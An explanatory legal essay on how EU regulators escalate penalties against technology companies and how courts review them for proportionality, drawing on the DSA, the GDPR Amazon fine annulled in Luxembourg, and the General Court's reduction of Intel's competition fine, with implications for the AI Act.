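# Proportionality and the escalation of penalties by AI regulators

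## How regulators penalise technology companies and how courts review them

Proportionality is the legal principle that a public measure must suit its aim, go no further than needed and not impose an excessive burden. It limits what regulators can do to companies that break the rules, because a company that thinks its penalty is too harsh can ask a court to cancel or reduce it. Regulators usually ask for information first, order changes or impose fines later, and use the heaviest measures last, if at all. This sequence, from a request for information up to a ban, is called an escalation ladder, and each measure is a step.

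The European Union has set out its ladder of penalties in unusual detail. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, and its AI Act covers, among others, the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Under both laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates and fines companies, and the EU's courts in Luxembourg review its decisions. The Commission has used the DSA for longer, so the DSA is the better example.

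### From complaint to payment

Imagine a video platform, Plover, with €10 billion in yearly worldwide sales and a very large EU audience. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of the advertisements they carry, so that researchers and users can spot scams. Plover's archive leaves out half of its advertisers.

A user in Portugal complains to the Portuguese Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA. Under the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022), that authority assesses the complaint and can forward it to its counterpart in the country where Plover has its main European establishment. But only the Commission can enforce the duties that apply only to the largest platforms, so a national authority that suspects a breach of them asks the Commission to look into it.

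Commission officials then write to Plover for information, either by simple request or by formal decision. A company risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover if it gives a false or incomplete answer to either, or if it does not answer a formal decision. Other mild steps include orders to retain data and "regulatory dialogues", which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, listed alongside information requests in a written answer to the European Parliament (Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*).

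If the answers do not settle the matter, the Commission opens formal proceedings, and national authorities lose their power to pursue the same breach. Investigators may inspect Plover's offices and ask its engineers to explain its algorithms. The Commission then sends Plover preliminary findings, which set out its provisional case and the measures it is considering. Plover has at least 14 days to reply and a right to see much of the file. The Commission can base its final decision only on objections that Plover has had a chance to answer.

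If the Commission decides that Plover has breached its duty, it must order the company to fix the breach within a reasonable period, and it may also impose a fine. It is easy to miss that the fine is optional, because news reports lead with it. For this kind of duty, Plover must also draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of how it carries the plan out.

Plover can challenge the decision before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only. It has to cover the fine in the meantime. The Commission allowed three months for this in a 2010 decision against SAS Cargo and other companies, whose payment clause the legal database lagen.nu reproduces. Article 108 of the EU's 2018 *Financial Regulation* let a company that went to court either pay provisionally or lodge a financial guarantee until the litigation ended.

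When a court reduces a fine that has already been paid, the Commission must return the excess with interest. *The Commission must pay interest on fines it has unduly imposed* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) describes a fine of about €31 million on Deutsche Telekom for abusing its position in the Slovak broadband market. The company paid in January 2015. In December 2018 the General Court cut the fine by about €12 million, which the Commission repaid two months later. Deutsche Telekom then sued for interest for the four years it had been without that money and won about €1.8 million. The Court of Justice upheld the award in June 2024, almost ten years after the original decision to fine the company.

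### The measures and their order

A fine is a payment for a breach that has already happened. A corrective order is a binding instruction to change conduct, such as "complete the archive by 1 March". To enforce an order, the Commission can set a periodic penalty payment, a sum that accrues each day until the company complies. Plover owes no periodic penalty if it finishes the archive on time, and if it finishes late, the Commission may charge less than the sum it first set.

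Plover could also avoid a fine by offering commitments during the proceedings. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the case. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, describes this as in effect a settlement. If Plover breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case and fine it as heavily as for the original breach.

Interim measures are temporary orders that the Commission makes before it has finally established an infringement. It needs evidence that points to a breach at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. Because the Commission can order them early in a case, interim measures do not fit neatly on a scale from mild to severe.

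The closest thing in the DSA to a market ban is a temporary restriction of users' access to a service. The authorities must first have exhausted their other powers, and the infringement must persist, cause serious harm and involve a criminal offence that threatens someone's life or safety. An incomplete advertisement archive would not meet these conditions. Even when they are met, the Commission cannot itself block the service. It asks the national authority, which asks a national court, and the court can order a four-week restriction that can be extended.

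The legislature put the DSA's heaviest measure last but left much of the order and severity of the lesser measures to the Commission, which may open proceedings without first sending a simple request and may fine a first breach up to the legal maximum. However, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement when setting a fine, which favours lower fines for first offenders because they have no recurrence to count against them.

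### Turnover caps

That legal maximum is usually a turnover cap, a percentage of the company's yearly worldwide sales. Under the DSA it is 6%. For Plover:

0.06 × €10 billion = €600 million.

Periodic penalty payments are capped at 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Plover's turnover is about €27.4 million a day, so it could owe at most about €1.37 million a day and would have to defy the order for some 438 days before the total reached €600 million.

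The percentage varies by law. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of the biggest platforms, it is 10% for an ordinary breach (text in Prighter's *Chapter 5*), so Plover's ceiling would be €1 billion. For developers of general-purpose AI models, it is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*).

A cap is a poor guide to the fine a company will actually get. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, against the social network X: €45 million over misleading verification checkmarks, €35 million over advertising transparency and €40 million over researchers' access to data. The Commission said X's turnover had played no direct role in the calculation, the German broadcaster DW reported. According to The Jakarta Post's *X gets 140 million EU fine for breaching content rules* (2025), whose headline figure is in dollars,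 Virkkunen defended the amount as proportionate to the nature and duration of the infringements and the number of EU users affected.

### The three parts of proportionality

Virkkunen called the fine proportionate, a term that has a legal test. Remien (2012), in *Principle of Proportionality*, traces the modern EU wording of the test to *Schräder*, a 1989 judgment about financial charges on businesses, and finds three parts in it: suitability, necessity and balance.

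Suppose a town wants to keep parked cars away from a fire hydrant. Banning parking two streets away would fail on suitability because it wouldn't keep the hydrant clear. Towing every car would fail on necessity if a €50 ticket kept the space just as clear. Suppose instead that tickets and towing fail, and only crushing the cars would keep the space free. Crushing them would pass on suitability and necessity, because it works and nothing milder works as well. It would fail on balance because destroying someone's car over a five-minute stop is too heavy a burden for what the town gains.

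The necessity test is the part of proportionality review that bears most directly on escalation ladders. A court asks whether a milder measure would have achieved the same result, but it does not require the authority to have tried that measure first. A town that can show its drivers throw their tickets away may begin with towing. By the same reasoning, a regulator with good evidence that a warning would fail can skip the warning.

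Judges also vary in how strictly they apply the test. *Proportionality*, by Young and de Búrca, introduces a set of studies of the principle across Europe, including one by Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, and Christoph Sobotta. According to Kokott and Sobotta, when a case involves policy choices or complex technological questions, the Court strikes a measure down only if it is manifestly disproportionate, but compensates by examining the regulator's reasons and evidence more closely. Where a measure affects human rights, the Court reviews the outcome itself more strictly. The Court could take either approach in technology cases, since they can involve both difficult technical judgements and freedom of expression. Young and de Búrca also report another chapter's finding that the Court often never reaches the third part of the test, balance.

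### Where the principle comes from

The Court of Justice developed proportionality in its case law, and the member states later wrote it into the treaties. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the treaty's *Common Provisions*, states that EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Article 49(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers punishment: "The severity of penalties must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence." The official explanation, reprinted by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in *Article 49*, traces this sentence to the member states' shared constitutional traditions and the Court's case law. Although the sentence refers to criminal offences, lawyers also apply it to regulators' fines. *Proportionality of EU Competition Fines*, an article in the journal *World Competition*, interprets it as prohibiting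 competition fines that are out of proportion to the gravity of the infringement.

EU laws also routinely require penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The phrase appears in the DSA's rules for national penalties and in the AI Act's rules for fines on model developers. The last two requirements can conflict. If Plover earned €40 million from the advertisers it kept out of the archive, and regulators catch one such breach in four, only a fine above €160 million would deter a company that weighs the odds. This is because a one-in-four chance of paying €160 million costs €40 million on average. Yet an official who looked only at the seriousness of the breach, a patchy archive over a few months, might think €30 million was enough. The dissuasive fine is then more than five times the proportionate one. In the *World Competition* article's reading of competition law, the Commission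 must pursue deterrence *subject to* the Charter, so proportionality sets the outer limit, though someone must still decide how grave the breach was.

### The two questions a court can ask

When Plover goes to court, the judges can face two questions. One is whether the Commission was entitled to take this kind of measure. To answer it, they examine whether the decision was lawful, on grounds that Galetta (2022) quotes from Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, and breach of the treaties or of any rule of law for applying them. Proportionality is one of those rules. If Plover wins on this question, the court annuls the decision, cancelling it in whole or in part. Plover might win without the judges discussing whether the fine was too large, for instance because the Commission relied on an objection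 it had left out of its preliminary findings.

The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines and periodic penalty payments under the Digital Services Act. This means they can cancel, reduce or increase the sum based on their own assessment of the right amount, even when the fine was lawful. They do not have this power over corrective orders, such as an order to rebuild an archive, which they can annul if it is unlawful but cannot rewrite.

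A regulator who expects this scrutiny has some reason to be careful, but will not necessarily start with low penalties. It could just as well investigate for longer and then impose an enormous fine. Virkkunen expressed a similar concern about review in January 2025, when members of the European Parliament pressed her to act faster against X and others. She answered that enforcement needed "decisions that stand in court", as Euronews (2025) reported. According to Electron Libre's *DSA*, an account of the same speech, she meant that decisions had to be solid if judges were not to overturn them. However, she was talking about evidence and timing, not the size of penalties.

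Regulators may also show restraint for reasons other than judicial review. Virkkunen said of the X fine, "We are not here to impose the highest fines", and added that companies which comply are not fined. That reason would hold even if courts never reviewed fines. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published less than two weeks before the X fine, attributed the slow pace of enforcement partly to the complexity of the law and also considered the role of geopolitics. The claim to test is therefore that regulators begin with mild measures and small fines because they expect judges to review them, and would begin with harsher penalties if they did not.

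## The legal test for imposing a fine at all

A European data protection regulator must establish that it may impose a fine before it sets the amount. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, that depends on whether the company was at fault and whether a fine is the right measure for the case. Luxembourg's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) examined neither point when it fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. Judges overturned the fine for this reason in March 2026, although they agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

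### The fine on Amazon

In May 2018, 10,000 people complained through the French privacy group La Quadrature du Net that Amazon showed them personalised advertising without their free consent. Amazon's main European company is based in Luxembourg, so the CNPD led the case. It opened an investigation in April 2019 and sent Amazon its objections in June 2020, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

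Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data. One ground is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without consent if it has a legitimate purpose, cannot achieve it as well in a less intrusive way, and does not override its users' rights. Amazon relied on legitimate interest for its advertising, but the CNPD concluded that the advertising did not qualify.

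The decision of 15 July 2021 combined a €746 million fine, a corrective order and a periodic penalty payment. Amazon had six months to comply, after which it would owe €746,000 for each day of non-compliance, as the Luxembourg Administrative Tribunal noted in a later order. The daily payments would have equalled the fine after 1,000 days. The CNPD had not increased its fines gradually to this level; its four previous GDPR fines totalled €7,900, according to Decision Marketing's *Court shoots down €746m ‘flawed’ Amazon GDPR fine*.

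Amazon went to court in October 2021. Two months later a judge suspended the corrective order and the daily penalty (Willkie, *Luxembourg Administrative Tribunal suspends injunctions imposed by CNPD against Amazon*, 2021). The tribunal upheld the CNPD's decision in March 2025 (CNPD, 2025), but the decision had no effect while Amazon appealed again. On 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court, the higher of the two courts, annulled the CNPD's decision.

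### Whether the company was at fault

Article 83 of the GDPR, which governs fines, does not expressly require fault. It lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" as one of eleven factors for the regulator to consider. The CNPD treated this factor as a question of how much to fine Amazon. It accepted that the company had not broken the law on purpose and had assessed its own compliance in good faith, and it counted this in the company's favour.

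On 5 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in two cases that a regulator must establish fault before it can fine anyone. One of them, *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), concerned a Berlin property company with about 163,000 homes. In June 2017 inspectors told the company that its electronic archive held tenants' personal data, and that they could not tell whether it needed to keep the data or had safeguards to ensure that unneeded data was erased. They asked it to delete the documents by the end of the year. The company replied that it could not, for technical and legal reasons, and later said it would introduce a new system. When the inspectors returned in March 2019, the company had shut down the old archive but had not yet moved the data. The Berlin regulator fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional breach.

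A Berlin court threw out the fine because it understood German law to let a regulator fine a company only after tracing the breach to an identified manager or representative. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allowed such a condition, and whether a regulator had to prove fault. The Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company without identifying the individual responsible, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

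Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU had argued that because Article 83 does not expressly require fault, each country was free to allow fines without it. The judges replied that the article lists intention and negligence among its factors but nowhere mentions liability without fault, and that its rule for companies that breach several provisions at once covers only intentional or negligent breaches. They added that if some countries required fault and others did not, people would have unequal protection and companies would compete on unequal terms.

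Negligence is not hard to prove under the Court's definition. A regulator can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not the company realised that it was breaking the law. For example, a hotel might keep copies of its guests' passports for ten years because nobody thought to delete them. The GDPR plainly forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need them, so a regulator could call the hotel negligent even if its manager sincerely believed that keeping the copies was legal. It would not matter if the owners had never heard of the copies, because a company answers for anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business.

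The other case, *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), involved far less money. In spring 2020 Lithuania's public health centre had a company build an app to monitor people exposed to Covid-19. The app collected the names, identity numbers, addresses and locations of 3,802 people in under two months. The centre neither bought the app nor signed a contract for it. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the developer €3,000. The centre argued that the developer alone was responsible.

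The Court of Justice held that an organisation that commissions an app and helps decide why and how the app will use personal data can be responsible for it, unless the organisation expressly objects before the app's release. The court repeated that a fine requires intention or negligence. It also held that a regulator can fine an organisation for what a contractor does on its behalf, but not if the contractor uses the data for its own purposes or in a way the organisation cannot reasonably have agreed to. A regulator therefore has to prove fault even if it starts with a small fine, such as €12,000 for a health agency, just as it does for a €746 million fine on Amazon.

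At the Administrative Court's hearing in January 2026, the CNPD conceded that it had never carried out this analysis. It had fined Amazon in 2021, more than two years before the two judgments. But the Court of Justice's interpretation of an EU law applies from the day the law came into force, so the Administrative Court held that the requirement had already bound the CNPD. Better preparation would have helped the CNPD only if it had guessed how the Court of Justice would later interpret Article 83. The lower tribunal heard the case a month after the judgments came out and still upheld the fine.

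Amazon had asked the courts to rewrite the CNPD's decision or, failing that, to annul it. The Administrative Court sent the case back to the CNPD. According to PPC Land, the court could not assess Amazon's negligence itself because Amazon had a right to have a lower court examine that assessment first. In December 2025, by contrast, French judges themselves reduced a separate fine on an Amazon warehouse company.

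### Whether another measure would do

The judges also found that the CNPD had not considered whether a fine was necessary. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a regulator warn a company about its planned use of data, reprimand it for a breach, order it to comply, or restrict or ban its use of data. The regulator can impose a fine "in addition to, or instead of" these measures.

The Court of Justice explained how regulators should choose among corrective measures in *Land Hessen*, a September 2024 judgment reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024). An employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked up a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, had her confirm in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on, and reported the breach to the regulator of the state of Hesse. The bank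 did not tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained. The regulator decided against any corrective measure, and the customer sued to make the regulator act against the bank and fine it.

The Court held that the customer had no right to a fine. A regulator that finds a breach must use its corrective powers when, and only when, doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. In exceptional cases it may refrain, for example when a company already had suitable safeguards, ended the breach as soon as it learned of it, and made sure it would not happen again. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the Hesse regulator had stayed within these limits, according to its press release, *Personal data protection* (2024).

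*Land Hessen* upheld a regulator's freedom to be lenient when a complainant wanted it to be stricter. Luxembourg's judges used the same reasoning against the CNPD, which had imposed a fine. If a breach does not automatically call for a fine, a regulator must decide that the particular breach warrants one before imposing it. The CNPD had listed the factors in Article 83 and concluded that a fine was justified, without comparing a fine with the other measures. It had told the court that fines were "the rule" for breaches of the GDPR.

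That position had some support in the GDPR's preamble, which states that regulators should impose penalties, including fines, "for any infringement". The preamble mentions a reprimand as an alternative for minor breaches and for individuals whom a fine would burden too heavily, but Amazon's advertising system was not a minor matter. The Court of Justice took this passage into account in *Land Hessen* and still held that a regulator need not fine every breach. The Luxembourg court did not rule out a fine for Amazon, but it objected that the CNPD had imposed one almost automatically, as the Reuters journalist Foo (2026) reported in *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*.

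Either of the two omissions was enough to annul the decision, according to PPC Land. The short summary in *Aperçu des mois de février et mars 2026* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union bulletin on national rulings, gives only the lack of a negligence analysis as the reason for the annulment, but press accounts of the judgment consistently describe both omissions.

### What survived, and how each side read it

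The court upheld most of the CNPD's case against Amazon. It confirmed that legitimate interest had not justified Amazon's advertising, that the company had told users too little about how it used their data, and that it had breached their rights to see, correct and erase that data.

The judges set aside the finding on the right to object, which lets users tell a company to stop using their data. In its objections of June 2020, the CNPD had discussed Amazon's opt-out only as part of the argument about legitimate interest. It first presented the opt-out as a separate breach in the final decision, when Amazon could no longer reply. Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg business magazine, lists this right among the confirmed breaches, but the Court of Justice bulletin is clear that the judges excluded it.

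Both sides told the court in January 2026 that Amazon had complied with the corrective order and was now asking users for consent, so the judges had nothing left to decide about the order or the daily penalty.

In its statement on the ruling, the CNPD (2026) wrote that its main action "has borne fruit" and that the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety". It blamed the loss of the fine on case law that came after its decision, and mentioned negligence but not its failure to consider other measures. The omission is convenient because, although *Land Hessen* also came later, the text of the GDPR already required regulators to decide *whether* to fine as well as how much.

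The CNPD's claim that it made Amazon comply is plausible but hard to verify. The order was suspended for most of the period in which Amazon changed its system, so the daily penalty was not forcing it to act. Amazon may have made the changes because it risked losing in court, or for other reasons.

The court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine because of two questions that come before the amount, so a much smaller fine reached in the same way would also have been unlawful. It did not rule that €746 million was too much, although Amazon told Paperjam that the court had "recognised our position" and again called the fine disproportionate.

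Amazon also said that it had acted in good faith under an "ambiguous new privacy law" that came with no clear guidance. This is probably its best argument on negligence. The CNPD must judge the company by the law and practice from April 2019 onwards, when the GDPR had applied for less than a year. Amazon could have been unaware that it was breaking the rules on legitimate interest if they were unclear, but good faith will not be a defence if an informed company could already see that those rules did not cover this kind of advertising.

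The CNPD said in its statement that it would continue to handle the case but gave no date for a new decision. It is unclear whether the CNPD has since issued one.

### Considering milder measures without trying them

The ruling requires the CNPD to consider milder measures and show why they would be insufficient, but not to have tried them. The same is true of the necessity test in general. Neither the GDPR nor *Land Hessen* sets a fixed order for the measures.

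Suppose Plover, the imaginary video platform, has kept the viewing histories of people who closed their accounts and sold advertising based on them for two years. The regulator could reason as follows. It is too late for a warning, because warnings are for data use that a company is still planning. A reprimand would record the breach but leave Plover with the money it made. An order would make Plover erase the histories but not give up the money, and other platforms would learn that they can wait for a regulator's letter before they comply. A ban on all of Plover's advertising would go much further than the breach requires. The regulator therefore combines an order with a fine. It could write down this reasoning in a page or two, and a court could check each step.

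Whether a fine is necessary depends on what the regulator wants to achieve. If it only wants Plover to stop, an order may be enough, and a fine would fail the necessity test as soon as Plover complied. But fines also serve to deter. The Court of Justice described them in *Deutsche Wohnen* as "a key element" in protecting people's rights because of their deterrent effect. A fine can therefore be necessary even after a company has complied, if companies would otherwise expect to break the law until they were caught and then avoid a fine by stopping.

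Because Amazon now complies, the CNPD can no longer justify a fine as a way to change the company's conduct. It will have to justify any fine by Amazon's past breaches and by its effect on others. Compliance alone does not put Amazon in the position of the savings bank in Hesse, which dealt with its employee and reported the breach itself before any regulator was involved. Amazon defended its system for years after the CNPD had objected to it.

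The CNPD's recital of the Article 83 factors did not satisfy the Administrative Court, which suggests that judges will look for reasons tied to the case. A regulator that pastes the same comparison into every decision would therefore probably fail the test. How detailed the reasons must be will become clearer only when a court reviews a decision in which the regulator has made a real attempt to give them.

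### Earlier warnings and ignored orders as evidence

A regulator still has good reason to start with a milder measure, because if the company ignores it, the regulator will already have much of the evidence for a fine.

A company that inspectors have already warned can hardly claim that it did not know. Inspectors told Deutsche Wohnen in June 2017 that its archive was a problem, eleven months before the start of the period for which the Berlin regulator fined it. The regulator could then describe the breach as intentional. Without the inspection, it would have had to show that a property company must have understood the rules on erasing tenants' files, which may be true but is easier to dispute.

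A company that ignores an order for a year also gives the regulator evidence that the milder measure did not work. A regulator that has never written to the company must instead predict how it would respond to an order, and the company's lawyers can argue that it would have obeyed. The evidence is weaker if the company had a serious reason for not complying. Deutsche Wohnen said that it was unable to delete the documents, and if that was true, a court might reject the regulator's view that the company was defiant. Failing to comply with an order that a judge has suspended, as happened in Amazon's case, is not defiance either.

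The GDPR gives both kinds of evidence formal weight. Article 83 tells regulators to consider a company's earlier infringements and whether it complied with earlier measures on the same subject. It also makes disobedience an infringement in its own right, with a turnover cap of 4%. For some duties, such as building data protection into a product's design, the ordinary cap is 2%. If Plover, with its €10 billion in yearly sales, breached only a duty of this kind, its maximum fine would be:

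0.02 × €10 billion = €200 million.

If the regulator ordered Plover to fix the product and Plover refused, the maximum for the refusal would be:

0.04 × €10 billion = €400 million.

A regulator can therefore have a legal reason to begin with a letter or an order even if it does not want to be lenient. This supports part of the claim that court review encourages escalation ladders, because a regulator that starts with milder steps has better proof when it gets to court. It does not explain why a first *fine* would be small, since judges check for fault and necessity whatever the size of the fine.

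### What carries over to the AI Act

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model only if the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The Court of Justice had to infer the same requirement from the GDPR, which does not state it explicitly.

The definition of negligence probably carries over too, although no court has had to decide this. The Court of Justice took the definition it uses for personal data from competition law, where the provision on fines also refers to companies that act intentionally or negligently. If it applies, a developer could not defend itself by saying that its directors knew nothing of a breach by its engineers. It could still argue, as Amazon does, that the law was new and its meaning was uncertain. That argument weakens as regulators publish guidance and courts decide cases, and an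 early letter from the Commission explaining what it considers a breach would weaken it too.

The Commission also has a duty to consider milder measures, but in a more general form. It must respect proportionality, including the necessity test, in everything it does. *Land Hessen*, however, interpreted the GDPR's own list of corrective measures and its statement that fines come in addition to them or in their place. A developer could not rely on that wording against the Commission and would have to base its argument on the AI Act and the general principle of proportionality. The Luxembourg ruling would not bind the EU's courts, though they might find its reasoning persuasive.

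## How courts in the EU change the size of a fine

The CNPD lost its €746 million fine on Amazon because it had not properly answered questions that it should have settled before choosing an amount. Even when a regulator does answer those questions properly, judges can still change the amount. The fullest record of such changes comes from EU competition law, which forbids cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position. In December 2025 the General Court cut a competition fine on the chipmaker Intel by 37%, after ruling that the fine was lawful and proportionate.

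### How the Commission calculates a competition fine

The law on competition fines requires the European Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and to keep the fine below 10% of the company's turnover. The rest of the method comes from guidelines that the Commission wrote for itself in 1998 and replaced in 2006. According to the Commission's 2011 factsheet *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*, the 1998 guidelines had produced fines that were too low for large companies and repeat offenders.

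The 2006 method starts from the company's yearly sales of the product concerned, usually in the last full year of the infringement. The Commission takes up to 30% of those sales, depending on the gravity of the infringement, and for cartels it tends to choose between 15% and 20%. It then multiplies this amount by the number of years the infringement lasted. Under the 1998 guidelines, each year had added at most 10% to the fine, so the change made long infringements much more expensive. Members of a cartel also pay a one-time "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of a year's sales, which is meant to deter companies from joining even a short-lived cartel.

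Suppose Plover, the imaginary video platform, pays phone makers for three years not to install a rival's app. It earns €1 billion a year in the EU from the service concerned, and the Commission sets the gravity percentage at 10%. The basic amount is:

€1 billion × 0.10 × 3 = €300 million.

The Commission can then lower this sum if, for example, the company played a limited role or a public authority encouraged the conduct. It can raise the sum if the company obstructed the investigation or has committed a similar infringement before. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) reported that the new guidelines doubled the maximum increase for repeat offenders from 50% to 100% and began to count infringements that national competition authorities had punished. The increase applies to each earlier infringement. Plover could pay up to €600 million if it had one earlier infringement and up to €900 million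 if it had two. Three could raise the sum to €1.2 billion, but the cap would limit the fine to €1 billion, a tenth of Plover's worldwide sales.

After applying the cap, the Commission can still reduce the fine for a company that helped to expose a cartel, settled a cartel case or could not survive the payment.

A first fine can still be large, even though the repeat-offender increase makes it smaller than a later fine for the same conduct. Google's first competition fine from the Commission, in 2017, was €2.42 billion. Intel's first, in 2009, was €1.06 billion, then the largest the Commission had imposed on any company for a breach of competition law. The Commission imposed both fines knowing that the EU courts could review the full amount, which counts against the idea that the prospect of review is enough to make a regulator start with low fines.

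### The power to replace the amount

Article 261 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows EU laws to give the courts unlimited jurisdiction over penalties. Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition regulation, gives them this jurisdiction over competition fines. The General Court's ruling on Intel, *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)* (2025), explains the extent of this power.

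As with fines under the Digital Services Act, the judges can change the amount without finding an error. The 2006 guidelines bind the Commission but not the judges, who may still draw on them. Up to the day they rule, the judges can also consider information that the Commission did not have to include in its decision. If they set a new amount, the law treats the Commission's decision as if it had always contained that amount.

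The courts can also increase a fine, so a company takes some risk when it asks them to review the amount. The Commission reminded the judges of this power in Intel's case. It argued that Intel had been overwhelmingly dominant, with a single serious competitor, and that any change to the gravity percentage should be an increase. Intel argued that the Commission should have used its average sales over the whole infringement instead of its sales in one year. The Commission replied that the average would have produced a higher fine, and Intel had no effective answer.

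### Intel's two fines

Intel's smaller competitor AMD complained to the Commission in 2000. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for eight kinds of conduct between October 2002 and December 2007, which it treated as a single infringement. Five were pricing practices, mainly rebates that rewarded computer makers for staying loyal to Intel. The other three were payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to cancel, delay or limit the sale of computers with AMD chips. Competition lawyers call these "naked restrictions" because their only purpose is to keep a competitor out.

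The General Court upheld the whole decision in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Microprocessors market*, press release, 2025). In January 2022 the General Court annulled the findings on the pricing practices. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it did so because the Commission had made errors in the economic analysis meant to show that the rebates could shut out even a competitor as efficient as Intel. The Commission had also failed to consider properly how long the rebates lasted and how much of the market they covered.

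The €1.06 billion fine covered all eight kinds of conduct together, and most of the case behind it had failed, so the court annulled the entire fine. It did not rule that the amount was disproportionate, and it would have annulled a fine half the size for the same reason.

Intel had not appealed against the findings on the naked restrictions, so they became final. In September 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376,358,000 for these alone. It used the same method as in 2009 with new inputs:

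| | 2009 fine | 2023 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Sales counted | Chips for desktops, notebooks and servers, 2007 | Chips for desktops and notebooks, 2006 |
| Gravity percentage | 5% | 4% |
| Duration multiplier | 5.5 | 3.16 |
| Fine | €1.06 billion | €376,358,000 |

The Commission did not add a sum for deterrence or adjust either fine for aggravating or mitigating circumstances, so it is possible to work backwards to the sales figure for 2023:

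€376,358,000 ÷ (0.04 × 3.16) ≈ €2.98 billion.

Intel thought the new fine was far too high. The naked restrictions had affected only 8.2% of the computer chips covered by the original case, yet the new fine was 35.5% of the old one. A fine reduced in proportion to the number of chips would have been about €87 million. Intel also noted that the new fine was close to three-eighths of the original, as if the Commission had counted three surviving kinds of conduct out of eight. *Intel saga may finally be at an end*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports another of Intel's complaints, that the gravity percentage had fallen by only a fifth although the most significant parts of the case had gone.

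### A lawful fine, cut by 37%

The General Court first asked whether the €376 million fine was lawful, and it rejected every argument that it was not.

On proportionality, the judges asked whether the fine matched the factors that the Commission had used to assess the gravity of the infringement, and whether it had applied those factors consistently and with objective justification. This review is narrower than the three-part test of suitability, necessity and balance. The judges did not ask whether a smaller fine would have deterred Intel just as well.

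The court readily accepted the 4% figure, calling it neither exaggerated nor insufficient. Intel had openly tried to push one of its few competitors out of the market, which in the court's view justified a "non-symbolic" percentage. The Commission could have gone as high as 30% in an exceptionally serious case, but it chose a low figure, one percentage point below the one for 2009, to reflect the limited scope of the naked restrictions.

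The Commission was also entitled to count all of Intel's desktop and notebook sales in Europe, even though the restrictions affected only a few models, because the guidelines measure a company's weight in the market concerned.

The judges found the fine lawful, "in particular in the light of the principle of proportionality", and then considered Intel's separate request for a reduction. They reasoned that several amounts can comply with EU law, and that unlimited jurisdiction lets them pick the one they think fits best. They considered it "possible, fair and appropriate" to give two facts more weight than the Commission had.

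One factor was the modest number of computers involved. A legal argument based on this fact had already failed, and the Commission had not been obliged to adjust the sales figure for it. But the judges thought it should count for more in the final amount of the fine.

The other was a 12-month gap between the restrictions on HP and those on Lenovo. The Commission had already excluded this gap when it calculated its multiplier. November 2002 to December 2006 is 50 months, and subtracting 12 leaves 38 months, or about 3.16 years, which is the multiplier it used. The judges acknowledged this and decided to "accentuate" the gap anyway.

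They concluded that €376 million was "not the most appropriate possible" fine and reduced it by 37%:

€376,358,000 × 0.63 = €237,105,540.

The court did not explain why it reduced the fine by 37%, or how much each fact contributed. A commentary on LexBlog notes that the court made a single overall reduction instead of recalculating each factor. The Commission's formula would give the same sum if the gravity percentage were about 2.5% instead of 4%, or if the duration were about two years instead of 3.16.

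The judges had already held that Intel's fine was proportionate before they reduced it by €139 million, so the reduction did not correct a disproportionate penalty. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the ruling as an example of the court adjusting a fine "for fairness and proportionality", which is right about fairness but misleading about proportionality.

The amount is not yet final because Intel has appealed to the Court of Justice. MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026) reported in April that the appeal had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, and it seems to be still pending. The Court of Justice will consider only points of law, so Intel cannot simply ask it for a lower fine.

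### What a regulator can predict

A regulator has fairly clear ways to keep its decision from being annulled, such as checking its economic analysis, giving the company a hearing and explaining its reasons. The Intel ruling gives no similar guidance on how to keep the fine from being reduced. The court cut the fine by more than a third even though the Commission had followed its guidelines and made no legal error.

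After this ruling, the Commission can expect judges to want a visible reduction in the fine when an infringement affected few products or had a long pause in the middle. But it cannot work out how large the reduction should be. If it had used 3% for Intel, the fine would have been about €282 million, still well above the amount the court set. Nothing in the guidelines or the Commission's 2009 decision pointed to 2.5%.

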